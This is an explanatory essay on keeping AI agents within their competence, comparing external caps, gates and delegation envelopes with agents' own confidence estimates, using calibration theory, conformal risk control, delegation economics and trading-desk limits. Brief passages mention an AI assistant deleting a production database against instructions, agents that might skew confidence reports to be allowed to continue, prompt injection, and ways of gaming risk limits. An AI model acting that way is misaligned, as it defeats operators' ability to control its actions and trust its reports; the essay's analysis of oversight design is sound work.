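# External limits versus self-assessment for keeping AI agents within their competence

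## Two ways to keep an agent within its competence

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks, such as sending messages, editing files and placing orders, as well as answering questions. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools for acting at its own discretion. Agents handle some tasks well and others badly, so the people who deploy them want to keep them to the tasks they handle well. Something outside the agent can restrict what it may do, or the agent can judge its own chances of success and stop when they look poor.

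*Understanding Cedar policies*, documentation from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, includes an example rule that could limit a customer-service agent that issues refunds. The rule permits the refund tool to run when the user is "John" and the amount is below $500. The software denies any request that no rule permits, so a $600 refund fails even though nobody wrote a rule against it. The check runs at a gateway outside the agent's code, and AWS promises the same result however the agent is built. The rule still leaves a large gap because it covers one request at a time. An agent that issued a hundred mistaken refunds of $499 would pass every check and cost the company $49,900.

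Suppose we replace the rule with an instruction telling the agent to stop and ask a supervisor if it is not sure that a refund is right. The agent might then catch some of those hundred mistakes, which the cap would allow. But it might also send $9,000 to the wrong customer with complete confidence, and there would be no cap to block the payment.

An agent's *operating envelope* is the set of actions, amounts and conditions within which it may act without asking. A *gate* is a check that inspects a proposed action before it takes effect and can reject it, as the AWS gateway does. A *hard limit* works from outside the agent, and the agent cannot override it. A *soft limit* raises a warning that the agent can override. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup's London trading arm makes the same distinction for human traders, between "hard" blocks that stop a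 trade and that the trader cannot override, and "soft" blocks that the trader may dismiss.

*Self-assessment* is an agent's own estimate of the probability that its answer or task will succeed. The estimate protects people only if it affects what the agent does. The agent may abstain, by declining to act or stopping partway, or escalate, by passing the decision to a human or a more capable system. The right threshold for escalating depends on how harmful a mistake would be compared with an interruption.

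### How often, and how badly

The average loss per refund request is the probability of a failure multiplied by the average cost of a failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) base their safety score for agents on the same calculation, multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity when it does. They measure the two factors separately. They also leave the safety score out of their overall reliability average, because an average can hide a rare disaster. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

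Multiplying the failure rate by the loss per failure can also hide differences in risk. An agent that loses $50 on one request in ten loses an average of $5 per request, and so does one that loses $50,000 on one request in ten thousand. A shop can budget for the first agent's losses, but the second may look flawless for months before a single failure bankrupts the business.

Self-assessment mainly makes errors less frequent, while a cap mainly limits their size. An agent that skips requests it would have got wrong makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones can be of any size. Under a $500 cap, no single refund can lose more than $500, and a limit on the daily total would restrict the loss from many small mistakes. A cap also blocks some errors outright, and an agent can require more certainty of itself when the sum is large. But a cap doesn't prevent wrong refunds of ordinary size, which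 are common. When Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models through a simulated customer-service desk, incorrect charges and refunds were the most frequent kind of violation.

### Ten refunds

How much self-assessment can lower the failure rate depends on what the agent's confidence tracks. Suppose ten refund requests arrive, and the agent would get seven right and three wrong. Agent A reports 70% confidence on each. It is perfectly *calibrated* because its stated confidence matches its success rate. The usual measure of calibration, *expected calibration error* (ECE), groups tasks into bands by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. Agent A's tasks all fall in one band with no gap, so its ECE is zero.

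The agent's confidence is still useless for deciding when to stop. If it has to stop whenever its confidence is below 80%, it does no work, and if the threshold is 60%, it makes all three mistakes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same 70% case to make the point that a calibrated model may give no indication of which answers are right.

Agent A's confidence lacks *discrimination*, the ability to separate successes from failures. The standard measure, AUROC, is the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. For Agent A, all 21 are ties, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

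Agent B has the same seven successes and three failures, but it reports 99% confidence on the successes and 90% on the failures. It is very overconfident, but its confidence scores perfectly separate the successes from the failures.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the seven successes | 70% | 99% |
| Confidence on the three failures | 70% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.28 |
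| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Told to stop below 80% | does nothing | does all ten, three wrong |
| Told to stop below 95% | does nothing | does seven, all right |

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) works through a two-answer version of both cases and concludes that the two properties are logically independent. Agent B is easier to repair, because anyone with a record of its past results can find the 95% threshold. Agent A's numbers don't contain the necessary distinction, so nobody can recover it from them.

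Real models fall between A and B in how well their confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, close to the average in the studies it reviews. Reducing that model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding 52% of its correct ones.

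### Competence and authority

The $500 limit restricts what the agent may do, but how well it can do the task doesn't change at that amount. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) defines competence as what an agent can infer or plan, and authority as the effects that the surrounding system will permit on the user's behalf. An agent can have either without the other. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) mentions a legal assistant that drafts a correct clause but has no authority to send it. The refund agent can have full authority to pay out $40 but no reliable way of telling whether the customer has already been refunded. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in organisations, also requires somebody accountable to accept the remaining risk. It states that establishing technical ability, permission or this acceptance does not establish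 the other two.

Limits usually concern authority (amounts, accounts, tools and recipients) because a gate can check these from the request. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) sets out which rules suit enforcement while an agent is running. The relevant facts should be visible before the action, the rule should be crisp, and the harm should be hard to undo afterwards. For a purchasing agent, requiring human approval for anything above €5,000 easily meets these conditions, but requiring that the ranking of suppliers be fair and open to challenge does not. "Attempt only the refunds you will get right" fails the visibility condition, even though it seems crisp, because no gate can check in advance whether the agent will succeed.

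The cap therefore uses the refund amount to judge whether the agent can handle a case, which works reasonably well only where larger refunds are also more difficult. A $900 refund on an unopened television may be trivial, while a $30 refund on an order paid partly with a gift card may be too hard for the agent. The cap blocks the television refund and allows the gift card one. A fair evaluation has to count the blocked television refund against the cap.

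The stand-in can also become outdated even if the agent doesn't change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose developers tested it under assumptions about how much prices move and how easily it can buy and sell. When a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, the test results are still accurate for the earlier conditions but no longer justify the agent's original limit. Shajari's proposed system would respond by shrinking the agent's positions, requiring human approval or letting it only make recommendations.

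### From an instruction to a measured limit

Between pure self-restraint and a fixed cap there are intermediate arrangements, and one step beyond the cap the agent's competence comes back in.

A written instruction works only if the agent follows it. Even a numeric rule such as "never refund more than $500" is an instruction rather than a hard limit when it is placed in the prompt, because the agent is the one applying it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

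With a soft limit, outside software measures whether an action exceeds the limit, but the agent decides whether to go ahead. This helps when the agent knows something the rule's author did not foresee. It fails when the misjudgment that led the agent to choose the action also leads it to override the limit, which seems likely in an overconfident agent.

With a hard limit, the agent doesn't decide for itself what it is competent to do, but somebody has to choose the size of the limit, often before seeing much of the agent's work. The remedy is to adjust the limit according to the agent's measured reliability. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a ladder of authority on which an agent moves up after a minimum number of review cycles with verified performance, and moves down automatically after a verified incident. A refund agent might start with a $50 limit, move to $200 once audits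 put its error rate below 1%, and fall back after a bad month. Its limit would then reflect its competence as measured by other people from its results, rather than its own estimate.

Zhang and Zhang see a danger in this arrangement because the tests, error rates and task histories used to justify giving an agent more authority often come from the same session that would receive it. They propose fixing a ceiling when the user first grants authority, "a bound that no performance can move". Below the ceiling, authority can shrink freely and grow with evidence, but any proposed authority above it does not take effect. Shajari's system also has a ceiling, and it uses measures of uncertainty as evidence to weigh, never as permission in themselves.

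A deployment can also use both methods. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) grades autonomy from level 0, where a human approves every action, to level 3, where the agent acts alone within its envelope and reports afterwards. At level 2, the agent works inside fixed boundaries and escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold.

### An envelope written down

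Armesto and Kolb give a formal definition of what they call a delegation envelope. Let A be the set of actions open to the agent at a given moment. The envelope D is

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

where ∧ means "and". An action is in the envelope when it fits the task as specified (σ), rests on admissible evidence (ε), follows a permitted method (π) and falls within the authority that the institution has granted (ι). Inside the envelope the agent acts alone. At the boundary it must ask, and outside it must escalate or abstain.

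The running example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting is rescheduled. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use the current travel policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old. It must refer international flights and larger fare increases to a human.

Software has to infer conditions such as "fits the task" from ordinary language, so it can seldom be certain that they are met. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a probabilistic version, in which an action qualifies if the probability that it meets all four conditions is at least α(R(a)). Here R(a) is the severity of the action, and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. In an invented example, a fare hold might need 80% and a wire transfer 99.9%. If the agent itself estimates the probability, the envelope depends on the accuracy of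 the agent's self-assessment, and overconfidence makes the envelope larger than intended.

They also require a condition on whole sequences of actions, because an institution may allow each of two steps but forbid the same party from doing both, such as drafting a payment and approving it. Such a condition would catch the hundred refunds of $499.

Tuan and Sanyal's envelope instead has five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, properties that must always hold, regulations and a level of autonomy. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines the envelope as the actions that remain after applying hard rules and a ceiling on risk, and the agent chooses freely among them. An action can satisfy every condition in these definitions and still be a poor choice, and Armesto and Kolb explicitly treat the quality of an answer and its authorization as separate matters.

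### What would count as bounding failures better

An agent that refuses everything never fails, so a comparison of the two methods has to hold the amount of useful work roughly constant. If both complete the same number of refunds, the method with fewer wrong refunds does better on frequency, and the one with the smaller worst loss, or the smaller worst loss in a thousand, does better on severity, though these may not be the same method. The comparison should also count the work each method hands to humans and the good refunds it blocks.

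The comparison should also cover attacks and unfamiliar situations. Zhang and Zhang point out that competence does not show that an agent can resist an attacker who plants instructions in the material it reads. Such an attack could raise both the agent's error rate and its confidence, but a hard limit would still hold as long as the attacker could not tamper with it. In an unfamiliar situation, a cap set for ordinary conditions may be far too generous, and an agent with good discrimination might notice the change first.

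Theory can establish what each method guarantees and under which assumptions. The richest evidence on how limits work in practice comes from trading, where firms set limits on people they also pay for their judgment. Desk rules, experiments with human traders and records of large losses show what happens when traders have reasons to push against their limits. The evidence on self-assessment comes from studies that compare models' stated confidence with their results, on single answers and on whole tasks, and from benchmarks that test whether agents stop or ask when they should. Experiments with limits on AI traders and records of agents at work are the closest evidence to the refund desk example.

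## What theory says each method can guarantee

An agent that judges its own chances of success needs a rule for when to act and when to pass the task to a human. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives one from two costs. Passing a task to a human costs c_l, the price of the human's time. Acting costs c_w, a larger amount, if the agent gets the task wrong and nothing if it gets it right.

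### The escalation threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent is right. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, and escalating costs c_l whatever happens. Escalating is cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

and rearranging gives

p < 1 − c_l / c_w.

The agent should act only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c_l/c_w, where c_l is the loss from a referral and c_w is the loss from an error. If an error is four times as bad as a referral, the threshold is 75%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 99%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's first theorem shows that, for a perfectly calibrated agent, this threshold gives a lower expected loss than any other. This holds only if some tasks have chances of success close to the threshold on both sides. If every task has either a 60% or a 97% chance of success, all thresholds between those figures lead to the same decisions.

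Their second theorem concerns an agent with a constant bias μ, which reports p + μ instead of p. This bias has the same effect as lowering the threshold on p by μ, so an agent that is ten points overconfident and is told to stop below 90% stops only below 80%. Expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction, because too low a threshold makes the agent act on some tasks where asking has a lower expected cost, and too high a threshold makes it ask on some where acting does.

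By the same algebra, acting on a task that the agent should have referred adds c_w × (threshold − p) to the expected loss compared with asking. This is close to zero for tasks just below the threshold, so a small bias does little harm. If the tasks' chances of success are evenly spread, the extra loss grows with the square of the bias. The worst case depends on the direction of the bias. An underconfident agent loses at most c_l per task through needless referral, while an overconfident one can lose up to c_w − c_l by acting when it should have asked.

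The derivation assumes that both costs are known and that the human is never wrong. If the human is instead wrong with probability h, the expected cost of a referral is c_l + h × c_w, and the threshold falls to 1 − h − c_l/c_w. For example, if the human errs on 4% of cases, a 90% threshold falls to 86%.

The rule dates back at least to the 1950s, when C. K. Chow was an engineer working on machines that read printed characters. He showed that such a machine does best if it rejects a character whenever the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad errors and rejections are. Machine-learning researchers now study this "reject option" under the name *selective prediction*, often without specifying how bad either outcome is. They compare a model's error rate on the cases it accepts with its coverage, the share of cases it accepts, and let the user choose a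 balance between them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also draw on work about "learning to defer", in which a classifier learns which cases to send to a human expert. They extend these ideas to language models and find that the models' implicit thresholds differ widely.

### A thousand tasks

Suppose escalating a task costs $5 and an error costs $50, which puts the threshold at a 0.9 probability of success. The agent receives 1,000 tasks, 700 easy and 300 hard. It would succeed on 97% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones.

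A calibrated agent does the easy tasks and refers the 300 hard ones. Its expected 21 errors cost $1,050 and its referrals cost $1,500, for a total of $2,550. An agent that estimates a 95% chance of success on the hard tasks attempts them all. It can expect the same 21 errors plus another 120, for a total cost of $7,050. The $4,500 difference matches the formula: 300 tasks × $50 × (0.9 − 0.6).

Sending every task to a human would have cost $5,000. The calibrated agent saves about half of that, while the overconfident agent is worse than having no agent. But like Agent B in the refund example, the overconfident agent is more confident on the easy tasks (97%) than on the hard ones (95%), so raising the threshold to 96% would recover the whole $4,500.

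If we add two tasks on which both agents would be confident but wrong, and would lose $100,000 on each, neither agent refers them and the totals rise to $202,550 and $207,050. Good calibration on the ordinary tasks still saves $4,500, but that is now only about 2% of either total.

The rule requires more certainty when more is at stake. If a mistake would lose $100,000 and a referral costs $5, the threshold is 99.995%. But an agent that is completely certain passes any threshold, and it is hard to check whether such certainty is justified. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than one in 20,000, a tester would need to see about 60,000 tasks without an error.

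A $500 cap per action limits the loss on these two tasks without requiring any information about the agent's confidence. We assume the agent still loses the full $500 on each.

| | Calibrated agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary tasks | $2,550 | $7,050 |
| With the two $100,000 errors | $202,550 | $207,050 |
| With the two errors and a $500 cap | $3,550 | $8,050 |

The cap saves $199,000 in both columns, but it also sends legitimate tasks involving more than $500 to a human. Each of these referrals costs $5, so the cap saves money overall if there are fewer than 39,800 of them.

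That is far more than the 1,000 tasks in the example, so in practice the outcome depends on how rare the disasters are. Suppose the cap blocks 50 good tasks in every 1,000, at a cost of $5 each, or $250 in total. Averting one disaster saves $99,500, which covers 398 such batches, so the cap breaks even if the agent makes one $100,000 error in about 398,000 tasks. This result depends heavily on the $5 figure. If each blocked task also loses $500 because a customer leaves or a price moves during the wait, the cap breaks even at about one disaster in 3,900 tasks.

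The cap still lets through repeated errors, like the hundred refunds of $499. An agent that makes the same $500 mistake 1,000 times loses $500,000, more than twice the combined loss from the two disasters. The operator therefore also needs a cap on the total over a day or a week. A daily cap of $5,000 limits losses to $5,000 a day however badly the agent judges its tasks, provided no action can lose more than the amount the gate checks.

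### A statistical guarantee from past results

The escalation rule depends on the agent's probabilities being right. Conformal risk control removes that requirement by using past results to choose the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents the method for any prediction system with an adjustable level of caution, and it also applies to an agent that can escalate.

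The operator collects n past tasks with known outcomes. For each task i and each possible confidence threshold λ, let L_i(λ) be the loss if the agent had acted only when its confidence exceeded λ. The loss is zero if the agent would have referred the task or got it right, and otherwise it is the cost of the error. No loss may exceed some known bound B. To keep the average loss to a target α, the operator picks the lowest λ for which

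(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B is the worst possible loss on the next task, whose outcome is still unknown. With 999 past tasks, a loss of 1 for each error and a target of 3%, the operator would choose the lowest threshold at which the agent would have made no more than 29 errors.

The expected loss on the next task is then provably at most α. If the threshold were chosen using all n + 1 tasks, including the next one, their average loss would be at most α. If each task is equally likely to come last, the expected loss on the last task equals that average. The procedure uses B in place of the next task's unknown loss, which can only make the threshold stricter. The agent's confidence doesn't need to be calibrated. Even if it is uninformative, the procedure still meets the target, but it may have to refer nearly every task.

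The "equally likely" claim assumes that the tasks are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling past and future tasks would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. This assumption fails if customers learn which stories get refunds, or if a calm market becomes volatile. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a version for shifts in the data, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) also relaxes the assumption. But whatever the method, past tasks provide no information about a change that left no trace in them.

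A second condition is that a stricter threshold must never increase the loss. The cost of errors meets this condition, but the total bill does not, because raising the threshold turns some free successes into $5 referrals. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) partly solves this problem for operators who choose from a finite list of thresholds, but they have to accept some excess risk, which grows with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as past data accumulate.

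The guarantee also covers only an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average runs over the past data used for calibration as well as over the next task, so an operator with an unlucky calibration sample can get a higher error rate than the target. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a program that outlines gut polyps in medical images to miss no more than 10% of each polyp's pixels on average, and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have gone somewhat over 10%. A company deploying an agent has only one split, which could be one of those over the limit.

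Self-assessment can come with a usable guarantee on average losses, but only after something else, such as an external cap, has limited B, the largest possible loss from one error. Suppose the operator wants an average loss of at most $3 per task. If one error can cost $100,000, the procedure needs at least 33,333 past tasks, all faultless, before it lets the agent act. A $500 cap on the loss from one error lowers that minimum to 166.

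### Capping someone who knows more

So far we have assumed that the agent reports its chances honestly, if not always accurately. Economists have long studied a harder case, in which the agent knows more than the person in charge (the "principal") but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström opened the subject with *On The Theory of Delegation*. In the version given in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the principal cannot steer the agent with payments and controls it only by choosing a set D of permitted decisions. The agent then picks its favorite decision from D. The principal wants the D that gives the best average result, given how the agent will choose.

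In one example, a human buyer orders stock for a shop owner. The right order is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000, and only the buyer knows the right amount. The buyer always wants to order $100 more. The owner's loss is the square of the gap between the actual order and the right one.

The owner could ask the buyer for the right figure and then place the order themselves. If the owner believed exact figures, the buyer would inflate them, so the owner has to discount them. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) sets out the standard analysis of this game, in which the buyer can credibly convey only a rough range. If the buyer always wants to order $100 more than the right amount, there are two ranges, below $300 and above it, and the owner orders the midpoint of the reported range, $150 or $650. When the right order is exactly $300, the buyer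 would like $400, which is halfway between those two orders, so the buyer has no reason to lie.

The owner could instead let the buyer place any order up to a cap. The best cap in this model is $1,000 minus the bias, or $900 here. The table uses the formulas to give the typical miss in dollars (the square root of the average squared gap).

| Buyer's bias | Buyer decides freely | Owner relies on reports | Buyer decides up to the best cap |
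|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $126 | $48 |
| $100 | $100 | $176 | $93 |
| $300 | $300 | $289 | $232 |
| $500 | $500 | $289 | $289 |

An owner who ignores the buyer and always orders $500 misses by $289. Reports become useless once the bias reaches $250, but a capped buyer remains useful until the bias reaches $500. At any bias below $500, the cap beats relying on reports. When the bias is small, most of the advantage comes from letting the buyer act on what they know, and the cap adds little.

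*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the best set of permitted decisions is a single unbroken range, and shows that they hold when the principal's and agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) finds that a single range is always optimal for decisions about one quantity when the principal is unsure of the agent's preferences and plans for the worst.

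The cap will sometimes block a good order. If the right order is $950, for example, the owner and the buyer both want an order above $900. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that the owner should keep the cap anyway, because with a higher one the buyer would place the larger orders too often. So a blocked order that everyone agrees was good doesn't show that the cap is too low.

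*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) shows that quotas and budgets can be the best arrangement for a principal who delegates many decisions and guards against the worst preferences the agent might have. For example, a buyer who wants more of everything but has a fixed budget must decide where the money matters most, which is what the owner wants too. This supports a cap on the total across decisions even where nobody fears a runaway series of errors.

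All of this relies on the agent's preferences changing with the facts. A buyer who always wants the largest possible order will order $900 every time, and the owner learns nothing. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) studies such agents and finds that a permitted range cannot reveal what they know. It instead examines vetoes, where the principal either accepts the agent's proposal or takes an outside option. Limits can also affect how much an agent tries to learn. In a model by Ball and Gao (2024), the principal may benefit from removing some middling options, because this makes staying uninformed less attractive to the agent.

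For AI, the uncertainty about preferences may be more basic. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models an AI that either shares its designer's aim or works against it, and the designer can't tell which. Suppose a treatment would help 30 of 100 patients and harm the rest, and the designer lets the AI choose 30 to treat. A friendly AI could help 30 people and a hostile one could harm 30, while treating nobody gives zero either way. Lowering the limit to 10 reduces both the possible benefit and the possible harm to 10 people. When the designer has no other way to restrict what the AI's data might reveal, every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case, so limiting the number of patients controls the stakes but can't improve the trade-off.

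Whether a language model is like the buyer depends on why its reports are wrong. If it overstates its confidence by a steady amount regardless of the consequences, the operator can measure the excess and subtract it. The economic argument for a cap is strong when the model's reports change depending on their consequences, as they might if training had rewarded the model for being allowed to continue.

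### How a risk limit can enlarge the worst losses

Trading firms often limit a trader's estimated risk as well as the amounts traded. The usual estimate is *value at risk* (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a stated period. Unlike a plain cap on amounts, a VaR limit allows large positions in safe assets, but Basak and Shapiro (2001) showed in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* that it can make the worst losses larger.

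The trader in this model starts with, say, $100 and must finish the year with at least $90 in 99% of cases, which requires buying protection against bad markets. The worse the market, the more protection against it costs relative to its probability of paying out. The limit doesn't restrict how much the trader loses in the remaining 1% of cases, so the cheapest way to comply is to insure fully against moderately bad markets and leave the worst 1% uninsured. Paying for this insurance leaves the trader with less money in good markets and in the very worst ones than they would have had without the limit.

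With the figures Basak and Shapiro use for their graphs, a trader without a limit would have about $45 left at the edge of the worst 1% of markets, and a trader under the VaR limit would have about $40. The trader under the limit never finishes between $40 and $90, because either the insurance keeps the total at $90 or above, or the total falls below $40.

The result assumes that the trader is risk-averse and bears every loss personally. It also assumes that markets are "complete", meaning the trader can buy or sell any pattern of payoffs, and that trading is continuous and costs nothing. The limit applies only to wealth at the end of the period, and nobody recalculates it before then. To prove that the average shortfall in the worst cases rises, Basak and Shapiro also assume a standard form of risk aversion (constant relative risk aversion), a constant interest rate and a constant reward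 for bearing risk.

Changing these assumptions can weaken the conclusion. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) allow prices to jump suddenly and find that the trader moves toward insuring against everything. Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses below the floor, valued at market prices, instead of their probability. A trader under that rule loses less in the worst markets than one with no limit. An absolute floor, equivalent to a VaR limit with a permitted probability of zero, also avoids the problem because it leaves no ignored cases where the trader could put the losses.

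### Traders who do not bear their losses

Basak and Shapiro's trader dislikes losing money, but Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, consider one who hardly cares about the difference between a large loss and an enormous one. This can be rational, because a trader who ruins a bank loses a job and a reputation, while the bank or its creditors bear the remaining losses.

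Armstrong and Brigo prove that a stronger limit than VaR, based on *expected shortfall*, makes no difference in their model. The trader can come as close as desired to the same maximum satisfaction with the limit as without it. Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst cases (the worst 5%, for example). It seems to answer the complaint about VaR because it takes account of the size of extreme losses, and international banking regulators endorsed it partly for its mathematical properties.

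In this construction, the trader takes a bet that nearly always wins a fixed sum and very rarely loses a huge one. As the disaster becomes less probable, the trader makes it just large enough to keep the expected shortfall unchanged. In the table below, the bet wins $100 unless the disaster happens, and the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is $10 in every row. The trader's displeasure at a loss equals the square root of the loss.

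| Probability of disaster | Loss in the disaster | Expected shortfall | Trader's expected displeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $450 | $10 | 0.21 |
| 0.01% | $54,900 | $10 | 0.023 |
| 0.0001% | $5,499,900 | $10 | 0.0023 |

As the possible loss grows without bound, the measured risk stays the same and the trader minds the loss less and less. The same strategy works for a larger gain if the possible loss is made larger still. A VaR limit is even easier to satisfy, because VaR doesn't count losses that are rare enough.

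The proof needs three assumptions. The trader's displeasure must grow more slowly than the loss, bounded by some power of the loss below one. The market must be complete, so that somebody will take the other side of such a bet. And the price of a payout in the worst markets, relative to its probability, must have no upper bound, so that selling insurance against a sufficiently remote disaster raises enough money to pay for the prizes. The standard Black–Scholes model of option prices meets the last condition whenever a stock's expected return differs from the riskless interest rate. Real markets don't offer bets of unlimited size at one-in-a-million odds, so the theorem is best read as showing the direction in which such a limit influences traders. Traders have found cruder ways around the limits they face in practice.

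A limit that penalizes large losses more than proportionally restrains this trader in many markets. Squaring each loss and multiplying by its probability gives 2,025 in the first row and about 30 million in the last, so a ceiling on that quantity would stop the construction early. Armstrong and Brigo prove this more generally for a risk manager who applies a conventional risk-averse measure of satisfaction to the trader's losses. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) extends the negative result to a wider class of risk measures. Its worst case is a trader who has limited liability and is otherwise indifferent to risk.

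Frequent checking also helps. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) applies the VaR or expected-shortfall limit continuously, each time assuming that the trader holds the present position for a short period. If the limit is strict enough relative to the asset's reward for risk, it caps the size of the position. For an asset whose price typically moves 1% a day, a one-day, 99% VaR limit of $10,000 permits a position of up to roughly $430,000. The trader can't make the disastrous bet because it requires positions above the cap. But if the trader may also deal in derivatives, which allow the same bet with a small position, Armstrong and colleagues argue that the limit fails again.

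An AI agent could have similar incentives even without a bonus or career. If its training gives one point for a completed task and zero for a failure, a $450 failure and a $5 million failure count the same, which is limited liability in Armstrong and Brigo's sense. An escalation rule that treats every error as costing $50 also ignores the size of the loss.

A cap on the loss itself holds in every case, not just in most cases or on average, so the objection to VaR and expected shortfall doesn't apply to it. How well the cap works depends largely on whether the gate can measure the possible loss. A $500 refund can lose at most $500, but an agent that sells an option for $500 may owe $50,000 later, and deleting a customer database can cause a loss without any payment.

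## How trading desks set limits and test their risk estimates

Trading firms have long had to limit people and programs whose orders can lose far more than they cost. They apply several limits in sequence because no single measure captures all the potential losses from an order. Suppose an algorithm on a share-trading desk tries to buy 40,000 shares in one company at $50 each, a $2 million order. This example is invented, but the types of control are standard.

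### The path of one order

The desk first needs permission to trade the product. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets the EU's standards for algorithmic trading. It requires a firm to block an order automatically if the firm knows that the trader has no permission for that instrument.

A price collar rejects orders too far from the market price, and other limits restrict an order's value, the number of shares and the number of messages sent to the exchange. Our desk has a hard limit of $5 million per order and a soft limit of $1.5 million. The $2 million order therefore raises a warning, and the trader in charge of the algorithm has to confirm it. If a typing error had added two zeros, the system would have rejected the $200 million order. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the total value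 of a basket of shares when a trader entered one incorrectly in 2022.

Someone could still split the $200 million into forty orders of $5 million, which is the same gap that let through the hundred refunds of $499. RTS 6 partly closes this gap with a "throttle", which switches the strategy off after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it back on.

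A position limit covers what the desk already holds as well as the new order. Our desk may own up to $3 million of any one company's shares, and it owns none of this company's, so the order passes. Firms can set similar limits on the exposure of a trader, a client, a desk or the whole firm.

The purchase would raise the desk's total holdings from $8 million to $10 million. The desk's limits on value at risk (VaR) and stress losses apply to the whole portfolio. Its estimated VaR would rise to $280,000, against a limit of $300,000. A stress limit caps the loss the desk would take in a specified bad event. If all share prices fell by 20%, the desk would lose $2 million, and its stress limit is $2.5 million. Many firms calculate these figures at the end of the day instead of for every order, so a desk can be over the limit for hours before anyone knows.

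A stop-loss limit requires a desk to cut its positions after losing a set amount, such as $400,000 in a month. A drawdown limit measures losses from the desk's peak profit. If the desk was $1 million ahead in June and is $500,000 ahead in August, its drawdown is $500,000, even though it is still in profit. Both limits use actual results, so a bad forecast doesn't affect them, but they take effect only after the loss. If the desk holds 40,000 shares that close at $50 and open the next morning at $40, it has lost $400,000 before it can sell any.

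The last control is the kill switch, which cancels orders that the exchange has not yet executed. It doesn't undo completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever it has bought. Firms need to use it quickly because losses can grow fast, as when Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

The table combines the rules with common practice where the rules leave the choice to the firm.

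| Control | Who sets it | Who may raise or release it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted products | Desk heads and risk managers | The same people, through a new approval | The system blocks the order |
| Order price and size | Trading, risk and compliance staff together | Risk and compliance staff must take part in any change | The system blocks the order |
| Positions | Risk managers, within the board's appetite for risk | Risk managers or a senior committee | The system blocks the order, or the desk must sell |
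| VaR and stress losses | Risk managers, within the board's appetite for risk | Risk managers or a senior committee, often temporarily | The desk cuts its risk or asks for a higher limit |
| Stop-loss and drawdown | Risk managers and desk heads | Someone senior to the trader | The desk cuts or closes positions, and managers review them |
| Kill switch | The firm, which names an owner for it | Only named people may restart trading | Trading stops |

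### Who controls the limits

The 2010 US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers, including those that let customers trade through their connection to an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, orders outside suitable price or size ranges, and apparent duplicates. These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer such as a hedge fund can't adjust the limits on its own orders. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

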